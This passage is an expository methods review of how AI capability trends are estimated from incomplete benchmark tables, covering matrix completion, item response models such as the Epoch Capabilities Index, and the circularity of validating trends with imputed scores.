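A method might do well on hidden scores by copying from a near-identical sibling model. To check this, they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one separately from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Two factors were still best for logits. For raw scores, the error was about the same with one, two or three factors, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The test is therefore good evidence that the best number of factors is small, but weaker evidence that it is exactly two.

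The sweep also used a different algorithm from the one in BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the sweep's algorithm Soft-Impute, but their formula keeps a fixed number of factors without shrinking them, so it is closer to iterative PCA. The sweep's algorithm has no separate model offset. BenchPress adds two factors to a model offset, which works like another factor with equal weight on every benchmark, so the completed table can have rank 3 before BenchPress converts it back to ordinary scores. The extra factor probably does little harm because BenchPress penalises large factors, but the sweep did not select this exact structure.

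Their other evidence comes from parts of the table with no gaps. They took the largest groups of models that had all taken the same benchmarks, subtracted each benchmark's mean, and measured how much of the variance the top factors explained:

| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
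| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two factors explain more than 90% of the variance each time, but the tables are very small. The largest contains 168 scores, about 6% of those observed. In a small table, a few factors also explain much of the variance whatever the scores are. A table with four benchmarks can have at most four factors, so the best two must explain at least half of the variance even if the scores are pure noise. With six models, subtracting the means leaves at most five factors, so the best two must explain at least 40%.

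The observed percentages are far above these minimums, so the correlations are real. But the sub-tables can't show whether two factors are enough for all 133 benchmarks. Models with complete results are probably prominent, and the benchmarks they share are probably popular, so a third factor that mattered mainly for specialised tests could easily be absent from all four sub-tables.

Predictions that explain 90% of the variance can also have sizeable errors. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained 10% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 6 points, since √0.1 × 20 ≈ 6.3.

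The number of factors seems to depend on which models and tests are in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, and by Ilić and Gignac, who found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

The first factor in the BenchPress table looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and ranking models by this factor closely matches ranking them by average standardised score, with a rank correlation of 0.893. This analysis used the completed table, and most of its entries came from BenchPress-style imputation, which could have produced some of the regularity. As a check, Zeng and Papailiopoulos correlated the models' positions on the factor with observed scores alone, and the correlation was still positive for 131 of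 the 133 benchmarks.

The second factor is harder to interpret. It has long-context and coding tests at one end and web-search and competition-mathematics tests at the other. It does not rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above the much newer GPT-5.5. Part of the contrast may come from the age of the tests, because one end includes older coding tests such as MBPP+ and the other includes mathematics contests from 2026. Few models are likely to have been tested on both, so filled-in scores probably influence this factor heavily.

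### Regression and its blank cells

A more direct approach is to predict a model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the most correlated benchmarks. The regression method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested selects up to seven such benchmarks, fits a separate straight line for each, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the lines that fit better. They used separate lines because two benchmarks often have only 5 to 12 models in common, which is too few to estimate several slopes at once.

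The method skips any pair of benchmarks with fewer than five shared models or too weak a relation. If a model has no scores on any of the remaining benchmarks, the cell stays blank. The best versions filled about 85% of the hidden cells. A similar method that predicts a model's scores from those of other models filled between 60% and 83%.

On the cells they filled, these regressions were about as accurate as BenchPress. The comparison probably favors the regressions, because they skipped the cells with the least supporting data, while BenchPress had to predict those too. But a blank cell is useful because it shows that the table has too little evidence for this kind of prediction. A complete table from BenchPress doesn't show where the evidence is lacking. An analyst who wants to average scores by year may prefer complete coverage, but the estimates for the extra 15% of cells depend most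 on the method's assumptions.

### CollabEval

In most of these methods, the filled-in value is the final answer. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses filled-in values to improve an estimate that still depends on real tests. Its table has a column for each prompt in a benchmark rather than one for the whole benchmark. Older "anchor" models have scores on most prompts, and a new model has scores on a small sample. An iterative SVD method, similar to iterative PCA, predicts the new model's other scores.

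The method then corrects the average for errors in the predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 prompts and gets 70% right. The completed table predicts 75% on those 100 prompts and 68% on all 1,000. The predictions were 5 points too high on the prompts the model answered, so CollabEval subtracts 5 points from 68% to get 63%. Averaging the 100 real scores with the other 900 predictions would have given 67.5%.

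Fisch and colleagues divide the prompts into groups and predict each group's scores while the real ones are hidden from the completion method. The check would be worthless if the method were given the 100 real scores, because it could just reproduce them.

They tested the method on five benchmarks, including MMLU and SWE-bench. With small samples, its confidence intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those from the sample alone. It needed about 45% of the prompts to be as precise as an ordinary average over 60% of them. Filling the gaps without a correction produced confidence intervals that missed the true value too often, and sometimes gave larger errors than ignoring the predictions.

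CollabEval's intervals remain valid in large samples even if the table isn't low-rank and the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only reduce the amount of testing it saves. The guarantee matters because individual prompts follow a simple pattern much less closely than whole benchmarks do. In some of the five datasets, it took up to 16 factors to explain half of the variance.

The guarantee requires that the choice of prompts is independent of the prompts themselves, as when the evaluator draws them at random. Nobody chooses public benchmark results this way, so an analyst can't apply the same correction to them. But if an evaluator ran a random sample of the missing model-benchmark pairs, the differences between the real and predicted scores would show how biased the filled-in values were on average.

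### MatrixFormer

In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters, on more than a million artificial tables with hidden cells. The tables had anywhere from very few factors to many. Some cells were hidden at random, and others were hidden depending on their values.

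MatrixFormer takes the whole table as input and processes it in eight rounds, each passing information along the rows and then along the columns. It produces a probability distribution for each empty cell and uses the mean as the estimate. It does not need retraining for a new table. In effect, the network uses the observed cells to infer which of the many structures in its training data the table resembles, so the analyst does not have to choose a rank.

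Saha and colleagues tested it on four collections of AI benchmark scores. They held out a tenth of the models at a time, revealed scores on up to 15 tests for each, and predicted the rest. They compared it with a form of regression that uses the correlations between all the tests. The errors below are in standard deviations of each test's scores, with 15 tests revealed:

| Collection | Models | Tests | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Regression |
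|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged from nine sources | 118 | 114 | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress table | 83 | 49 | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| MTEB, for text-embedding models | 263 | 56 | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU by subject | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables, while regression did slightly better on the full one. That is plausible, since a simple method can estimate correlations well from thousands of complete rows but less well when few models have scores on any given pair of tests.

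MatrixFormer's result on the early BenchPress table is less impressive than the gap between the columns suggests. The regression did about as badly there as predicting each test's mean, and MatrixFormer's error was still about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Saha and colleagues used the BenchPress data but left the BenchPress algorithm out of the comparison, so the results don't show whether MatrixFormer is better than BenchPress.

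### What the theory assumes about the gaps

Matrix completion can provably recover a low-rank table from a fraction of its cells. The standard proofs assume that every cell is equally likely to be observed, that enough cells are observed, and that the important information isn't concentrated in a few rows or columns. When gaps are scattered at random, weak and strong models are equally likely to have a score on any given benchmark, so the two groups have many benchmarks in common.

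Public scores violate the assumption that every entry in the table is equally likely to be filled. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and popular benchmarks have far more scores than the rest, and that one corner of their table is almost empty. They accept this because they want to predict roughly where a model would score, and a table that met stricter conditions would contain too little data. Release dates also influence which tests a model takes, and selective publication would make the gaps even less random.

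An extreme example shows why this matters for a trend. Old models A and B score 20 and 40 on an easy test. New models C and D score 30 and 60 on a hard test. Nobody has taken both tests. One factor can reproduce all four scores in many ways, including these two:

| | Numbers for A, B | Numbers for C, D | Easy test | Hard test | Implied easy-test scores for C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 20 | 30 | 20, 40 |
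| Twofold progress | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 20 | 15 | 40, 80 |

Both versions fit the observed scores perfectly, so the data can't distinguish between them. A completion algorithm would still return an answer. BenchPress would return the version with no progress, because standardising each test makes C look exactly like A and D exactly like B.

Real tables include models with scores on both old and new benchmarks, but the estimated trend can depend on a few of these models, even when the table contains thousands of scores.

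Imputation is also harder when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Saha and colleagues compared imputation methods on 42 small datasets from other fields, hiding about 40% of the values in different ways. Soft-Impute's error was 1.0 when values were hidden at random and 3.4 when the chance of hiding a value depended on that value. MatrixFormer's error rose from 0.9 to 2.0, although its training had included gaps of this kind. Part of the increase is an artefact, because they divided each error by the spread of the hidden values, and selective hiding makes that spread smaller. Comparing the methods with each other is fairer, and suggests that training on selective gaps may help but does not solve the problem.

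The most useful new scores for measuring how fast AI is improving would therefore be ones that connect old and new models. Running a few mid-range models on both old and new benchmarks would probably help more than adding many scores for the newest models on their usual benchmarks.

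## Estimating capability from the observed scores alone

A capability trend needs one number per AI model, which an analyst can estimate without filling in missing results. The analyst assumes that each model has a latent capability, an unobserved number that affects all its scores, and looks for the capabilities that best fit the observed scores. This approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who took different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to AI benchmarks.

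### The item response formula

The index uses this formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped function in METR's curve, which turns a logit into a score between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the logit scale, the formula is the straight line α_b(C_m − D_b), so the slope is the number of logits a model gains per unit of capability.

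Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the current index, illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 points in estimated capability on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models well within a narrow range, while shallow ones like WeirdML cover a wider range less precisely, often because they mix easy and hard tasks.

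In educational testing, b is usually a single question and the formula gives the chance of a correct answer. Ho and colleagues use the average score on a whole benchmark because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its weight without adding information.

The formula also lets scores fall to zero, below what a model gets by guessing on a multiple-choice test. Kearns adds a guessing rate c, which changes the formula to c + (1 − c)σ(α(C − D)). A score of 40% on a four-option test is then equivalent to 20% on a test without guessing, since (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. Ignoring guessing would raise the model's logit by almost 1, so old, weak models would look too capable and the trend would be too flat.

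### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Take the three models used earlier to compare simple filling rules. A scores 40% on an easy test, B scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, and C scores 60% on the hard test. A and C have no test in common. If both tests have a slope of 1, B connects them as follows:

1. B's logit is 1.39 on the easy test and −1.39 on the hard one, so the hard test is 2.77 units more difficult.
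2. A's logit on the easy test is −0.41, so B is 1.79 units more capable than A.
3. C's logit on the hard test is 0.41, so C is 1.79 units more capable than B and 3.58 more capable than A.

The formula then implies that A would score 4% on the hard test and C would score 96% on the easy one. With those values in the table, the average score would rise by 28 points a year, compared with 10 if we average only the available scores and 30 if we fill the gaps with 0% and 100%.

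The fitted capabilities imply a score for every empty cell, so this method can also fill in the table, much as a single-factor model would. But the implied scores are never used as data, so they can't make the capability estimates look better supported than they are.

The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had scored 30% on the hard test, C's lead over A would shrink from 3.58 to 3.04 units. Any other model tested only on the hard test would move down with C, so an error in one linking score can shift a whole generation of models. Many linking models reduce this risk because their errors partly cancel.

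B's scores also aren't enough to estimate the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, C would be only 0.90 units ahead of B. Estimating the slopes requires at least two models with scores on both tests. If two such models are one logit apart on the easy test and two logits apart on the hard one, the hard test is twice as steep.

Leaving cells empty does not correct for selective reporting. Suppose a model scores 60% on one test and 40% on another of the same difficulty and slope. If the developer publishes only the 60%, the fit overestimates the model's capability, by 0.41 units if the slope is 1. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results, and tries to limit the bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad.

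### The index as first published

Ho and colleagues, from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, fitted the formula to their table of 1,324 scores, which covers 38 benchmarks and 179 models with at least four results each. If a model had several scores on a benchmark from different test settings, they used the highest.

There are 255 numbers to estimate, one capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Two of them can be set arbitrarily, because the predicted scores stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which leaves 253 numbers to estimate. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

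Like BenchPress, they chose the numbers by regularised least squares, which minimises the squared differences between actual and predicted scores plus a penalty on large values.

The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time. They report an R² of 0.86 across the whole table and a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The 0.86 is higher partly because it also reflects differences between benchmarks, and it is easier to predict that scores will be lower on hard ones.

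An error of 10 points is large for predicting one missing score, but a model's capability estimate combines several scores, so their errors partly cancel out. To see how much the trend depended on particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of them 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full collection, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark produces the trend, but it can't rule out a bias in the whole collection, which they think probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

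### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics. It starts with prior distributions, which describe the values it considers plausible before seeing the scores. The fit then produces thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are consistent with both the priors and the scores. A model's index value is its average capability across these combinations, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those capabilities.

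The intervals include uncertainty about the benchmarks as well as the model. If two groups of models had no benchmark in common, many different gaps in capability between them would be equally plausible, so the intervals would be very wide. Regularised least squares would still return a single estimate of the gap.

The Bayesian version uses a beta distribution to describe how actual scores differ from the formula's predictions. This distribution only allows values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI first moves scores of exactly 0 or 1 to 0.001 or 0.999. The standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ is 2σ_b√(μ(1−μ)), where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, estimated from the data. The noise is therefore largest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

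Scores near the ends are still less informative, because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. With a noise level of 0.1 and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a single score would determine a model's capability about this precisely:

| Expected score | Noise in the score | Equivalent error in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 1.9 |
| 95% | 4.4 points | 4.4 |
| 99% | 2.0 points | 9.6 |

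An error of 9.6 is almost half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This is probably why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. Models that qualify keep all their scores, even those outside that range. The rule leaves out models that are too weak or too strong for most of the benchmarks they took, so a trend may lack points at both ends until someone tests these models on more suitable benchmarks.

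The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range. The prior for slopes has more influence: it assumes that slopes vary around a typical value, and the fit estimates how widely. When a benchmark has dozens of scores in the middle of the range, those scores determine its slope, but when it has only a few, the estimate moves towards the typical slope and so in effect relies on data from other benchmarks.

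Epoch AI fixes the values of two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, in every combination, so these values have no uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. The number of points gained per year therefore means little by itself, and comparing the rates of two periods is more meaningful.

### Why date and compute stay out of the fit

Suppose an analyst expects newer models to be more capable and builds this into the prior. Each model's capability estimate is then a compromise between its scores and the expected trend line. If the two are equally precise, the estimate falls halfway between them. A model whose scores put it 4 points above the line would get an estimate only 2 points above it, and a model with no informative scores would get an estimate on the line. Plotting these estimates against release date would show a neat trend that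 partly reflects the prior.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this circularity by using only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about how capability relates to release date, training compute or developer. A model released in 2025 gets a higher estimate than one from 2023 only if the scores support it. When Ho and colleagues plotted the estimates by date, the best models had improved at a roughly steady 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Because the fit did not use release dates, the rise is evidence of progress on these benchmarks.

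Release dates still have an indirect influence, because they affect which benchmarks people run on a model. The growth rate therefore depends on how well the fit connects old tests with new ones.

### Weak links and new benchmarks

Ho and colleagues limited their main analysis to models from 2023 onward because they had only a handful of earlier models, with too few shared benchmarks. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the estimated growth rate from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower before 2023, but the small number of shared benchmarks could also have distorted the estimates.

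The extended fit puts GPT-4 about 0.6 units above an early GPT-3 model and GPT-5 about 1.0 units above GPT-4. To many people, the first jump seemed larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the second jump feel smaller, but they warn that the estimates for early models are especially unreliable.

New benchmarks cause a different problem. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates their difficulty as a result. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new test, which is a logit of −3.9. The test's difficulty is about 19 points above the model's capability if the test is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 49 points above if it is as shallow as WeirdML. One low score isn't enough to determine the slope, so the difficulty estimate depends heavily on the prior for the slope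 or on the penalty.

Overestimating a test's difficulty can exaggerate the next model's progress. If a new model scores 40% on the test, the fit overestimates its capability until more mid-range results correct the difficulty estimate. The model's other scores limit the error, but a leading model may have few informative ones. Epoch AI re-estimates everything together when new results arrive, so older models' capability estimates can also change without new scores for those models.

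### How equal the steps are

According to Epoch AI, a 10-point rise on the index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ.

The objection is mathematically sound. An analyst could stretch the upper part of the capability scale and adjust every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores would stay the same, but a straight trend would bend upwards. The index rules this out by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve and differ only in difficulty and slope.

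The scores provide only weak support for that curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted hidden scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. But going from 90% to 99% takes more than six times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 59% on the S-shaped curve, and the same amount on the straight line.

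The choice of curve affects the shape of the trend much more than the order of the models. A stronger model ranks higher with either curve, but an apparent acceleration could come partly from the curve chosen, especially if the newest models have many scores near 100%.

### Whether one number is enough

A single capability number can't show that a model is better than its rivals at coding but worse at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues found that the formula predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

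High correlations between benchmarks make one number look sufficient to describe a model's capability. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and individual benchmarks. However, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and the index uses all of these benchmarks as inputs. Epoch AI also notes that sparse data spread over a long period inflates correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

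For example, suppose an old model scores 10% on both a coding test and a mathematics test. Two new models score 80% and 60% on coding, and 60% and 80% on mathematics. The correlation between the tests is 0.85 across all three models, but −1 across the two new ones alone. A single number would describe the progress since the old model well, but would not show how the new models differ.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a second dimension. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks and explained about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant compared with random data. It separated tests of computer use and office tasks from tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and those at the other end were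 all from OpenAI.

The analysis needed a complete table, so Epoch AI filled each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Claude models' missing scores were probably filled partly from other Claude models, which could make the family look more distinctive than it is. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a second dimension than a fit to observed scores would be. Ho and colleagues found mismatches on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench that point in a similar direction and do not depend on imputed scores.

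An analyst can add dimensions to the item response formula by giving each model several capabilities and each benchmark a weight for each one:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b1·C_m1 + α_b2·C_m2 − d_b)

Here the constant d_b represents the benchmark's difficulty. For the original data, a second dimension would add 179 capabilities and 38 weights, leaving fewer than three scores for each number in the fit. The axes are also ambiguous, because replacing "coding" and "mathematics" with "overall strength" and "coding minus mathematics" would not change any predicted score.

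Extra assumptions can resolve the ambiguity, but some would undermine any trend later drawn from the estimates. For instance, assuming that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last could stabilise the fit, but it would make the estimates depend on release order, when they are supposed to be independent of it.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and each requires at least two benchmarks in the field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. These indices show where a model is unusually strong, though an index based on only two benchmarks is likely to be noisy.

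### Capability or model size

Even if one number predicts most scores, it may not represent an ability. Kearns studied construct validity, which is whether a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

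The number of parameters in each model (the adjustable values that training sets) explained 47% of the variation in this factor. After Kearns removed the effect of model size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

His alternative lets size influence five separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It did better on two standard measures that balance fit against complexity. Kearns also held out one task at a time, fitted that task's relation to the capabilities using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the rest. His method had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for one based on principal components, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

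The evidence that size explains the general factor is mixed. Size leaves about half of the factor's variation unexplained. When Kearns applied a logit-type transformation to the scores but left size out, the dominant factor disappeared anyway. The three largest factors then explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, and adding size barely changed these percentages. Fitting straight lines to S-shaped data therefore seems to cause part of the apparent dominance of one factor.

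Kearns did not test the Epoch Capabilities Index, which already uses an S-shaped curve and covers more varied benchmarks. His argument still partly applies to it, because making models bigger can improve their scores on many tests at once, even if the tests require different abilities. The index would then summarize progress on its benchmarks reasonably well but be a poor guide to tasks that benefit less from size. His method would not suit a trend against training compute, because its capability estimates already include model size, and larger models usually take more compute to train.

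### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Anthropic fits them together to put them all on one scale.

The system card describes the link between the internal and public results as sparse, with few shared models and evaluations. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI values directly with the public index. An error in the link could shift the scores of Anthropic's models relative to those of other developers' models. It probably matters less for comparisons among Claude models, as long as they share many internal benchmarks.

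Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and few were close to the model's level, so its AECI value was unusually uncertain. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the value depends on which benchmarks are included, but it can't make up for a lack of harder ones.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two connected straight lines to the AECI values of its most capable models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three dates for the change in slope. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so the AECI rose faster in the later period every time, but how much faster depended heavily on the date. The latest date leaves very few models on the second line, which makes that line's slope especially sensitive to the uncertain value for Mythos Preview.

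Anthropic considers benchmark selection the greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable set could emphasise or play down the model's strengths. The system card says that removing some benchmarks and models confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but it concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The second statement is a better reason for caution, since outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the internal benchmarks.

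Such a bend can also appear by chance. Ho and colleagues simulated data with steady progress and applied a similar two-line test, which wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Anthropic tried to guard against this by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic continued to track the measure and gave the AECI trajectory its own section in the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

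## How a trend can be confirmed by scores it produced

If an analyst fits a trend to published scores, fills the gaps with values from that trend, and then compares the trend with the completed table, the two will agree no matter how the untested AI models would really have scored. Few people would do this knowingly, but it can happen by accident when one person fills in a table and another downloads it, or when the filled-in values depend indirectly on release dates. Other filled-in values are based on real test results, and agreement with those can be some evidence for the trend.

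### Points placed on a fitted line

Least squares chooses the line a + bt that minimises the sum of squared errors over the observed scores:

S(a, b) = Σ(yᵢ − a − btᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the logit of a score and tᵢ is the model's release date. Call the best values â and b̂. Suppose the analyst fills the gaps at dates sⱼ with the line's own values, â + b̂sⱼ, and fits the line again. The new sum is

S′(a, b) = S(a, b) + Σ[(â − a) + (b̂ − b)sⱼ]²

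The S(a, b) part is smallest at â and b̂ because the analyst chose them to minimise it. The added part can't be negative and is zero at â and b̂, so the same line minimises the whole sum, and the total squared error doesn't change. The proof also works for any other curve fitted by least squares, including an S-shaped curve or a regression on both date and compute.

The measures of fit do change. R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variation in the scores. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical error that noise causes in it, is

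√[S / ((n − 2) · Σ(t − t̄)²)]

where n is the number of points and t̄ is their average date. Filling in scores for later years leaves S alone but increases n, the spread of the dates and the total variation. R² therefore rises and the standard error falls, unless the slope is zero.

Take four models released in years 0 to 3, with observed logits of 0, 2, 1 and 3. The fitted line is 0.3 + 0.8t. It misses the four points by 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so the squared errors add up to 1.8. Extending the line fills years 4 to 7 with logits of 3.5, 4.3, 5.1 and 5.9. The last column below shows what the analyst would have found if progress had stopped and the four later models had really scored 3:

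| | Four observed scores | With four scores from the line | With four real scores of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| R² | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Standard error of slope | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 95% interval for slope | −1.0 to 2.6 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The four observed scores are consistent with no progress. After the missing scores are filled in, the slope looks large and precise, and the line's "validation" error on the later years is exactly zero. Against real scores of 3, its root-mean-square error would be 1.92 logits. For year 7, the line predicts that the model gets 0.3% of questions wrong, but the model actually gets nearly 5% wrong.

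Filling in more scores makes the false precision worse. With 96 values from the line instead of four, one for each later year, the standard error would be about 0.0005.

This procedure would also often find a trend in pure noise. Suppose the four observed logits are random draws from one normal distribution. A valid test at the 5% level would find a significant slope 5% of the time. Adding four points from the fitted line multiplies the test statistic by √(42/5 × 6/2), or about 5, because the sum of squared deviations of the dates rises from 5 to 42 and n − 2 rises from 2 to 6. The test then finds a significant slope 67% of the time.

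Statisticians know this problem from ordinary missing-data work. van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, explains that values filled in to minimise squared error are averages, so they vary less than real data. Analyses of the completed data can then give biased correlations, slopes and explained variance.

Filling gaps more accurately can make the estimate of a trend worse. *Imputation is not prediction* describes a simulation in which values from a regression line had a typical error of 0.725, while values from the same kind of line with random noise added had an error of 1.025. Yet the values without noise gave a biased slope and a confidence interval that was too narrow. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different random noise, can correct the false precision, but the filled-in values add no new evidence about the trend.

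### What an imputed score can add

The same conclusion holds for any method of imputation if we count all the data behind the fill. Let θ be the quantity we want to know, such as the rate of progress. Let O be all the data that went into the fill, and x̂ the imputed score. The method calculates x̂ from O, perhaps with some random numbers, so once we know O, the value of x̂ no longer depends on θ:

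P(x̂ | O, θ) = P(x̂ | O)

Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | O, x̂) = P(θ | O)

Someone who already has the observed data should therefore not change their mind about the trend after seeing the imputed scores, however many there are. This holds whether the scores come from a straight line or a sophisticated neural network. MatrixFormer, for example, was trained on artificial tables, which gave it useful assumptions about likely patterns but no test results for the models in question. A real score can contradict the trend because nobody can calculate it from the observed data.

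However, analysts rarely use all the available data to fit a trend. A trend in FrontierMath scores might use only FrontierMath results, while a method that fills in a missing FrontierMath score would also use the model's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Those results are real measurements that the trend had not used, so the imputed score does contain new information relative to the FrontierMath scores alone.

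Suppose the four early models in the example also took a second benchmark, where their logits were 1, 3, 2 and 4, always one higher than on the original. The four later models took only the second benchmark, and each scored 4. Subtracting 1 gives each a fill of 3. The slope over all eight models falls to 0.38, and the original line misses the later models by 1.92 logits. If the later models had instead scored 4.5, 5.3, 6.1 and 6.9 on the second benchmark, their fills would have fallen exactly on the line. The fills could have either matched the line or missed it, so a match would have been some evidence for the trend.

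It would still be weaker evidence than four real scores. All four filled-in scores rely on the same one-logit difference between the benchmarks, estimated from the early models. If developers have since tuned their models to the second benchmark and the real difference has grown to two logits, every filled-in score is one logit too high. Filling in scores for more models would not average out this error, because all the filled-in scores share it.

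An analyst who has already plotted the trend on the second benchmark also can't treat the filled-in scores on the original benchmark as separate confirmation, because they are the second benchmark's results converted to the original's scale.

### What agreement with the trend is worth

The value of a filled-in score as evidence depends on its inputs more than on the algorithm:

| What produced the fill | What agreement with the trend would show |
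|---|---|
| The model's release date or training compute | Nothing new about progress |
| The same model's scores on other benchmarks | Those scores fit the trend, if the relation between benchmarks has not changed |
| A fit that included later models | The trend describes the whole period, though an analyst at the time might not have predicted it |
| A latent capability fitted without dates | The observed scores behind the capability estimate fit the trend |

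A score filled in from a model's release date or compute would agree with the trend even if the model were much better or worse than expected. Filling in scores from compute and then plotting them against date has the same problem. Developers have used more compute over time, so the filled-in scores will rise with date whether or not the models' real scores do.

Many filled-in values are only partly circular, as when a date-based prior pulls capability estimates towards the expected trend. In the example, averaging the line's values equally with those from the second benchmark would halve the root-mean-square disagreement from 1.92 logits to 0.96, and readers could not tell this from the completed table.

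BenchPress and MatrixFormer fill in missing scores from a table of results on other benchmarks, without using release dates or compute. If the filled-in scores agree with a date trend, that agreement can therefore reflect real test results. But both methods can fall back towards averages when a model has few informative scores. A filled-in score for a model with 30 varied results is much better evidence than one for a model with two, although both look the same in the table.

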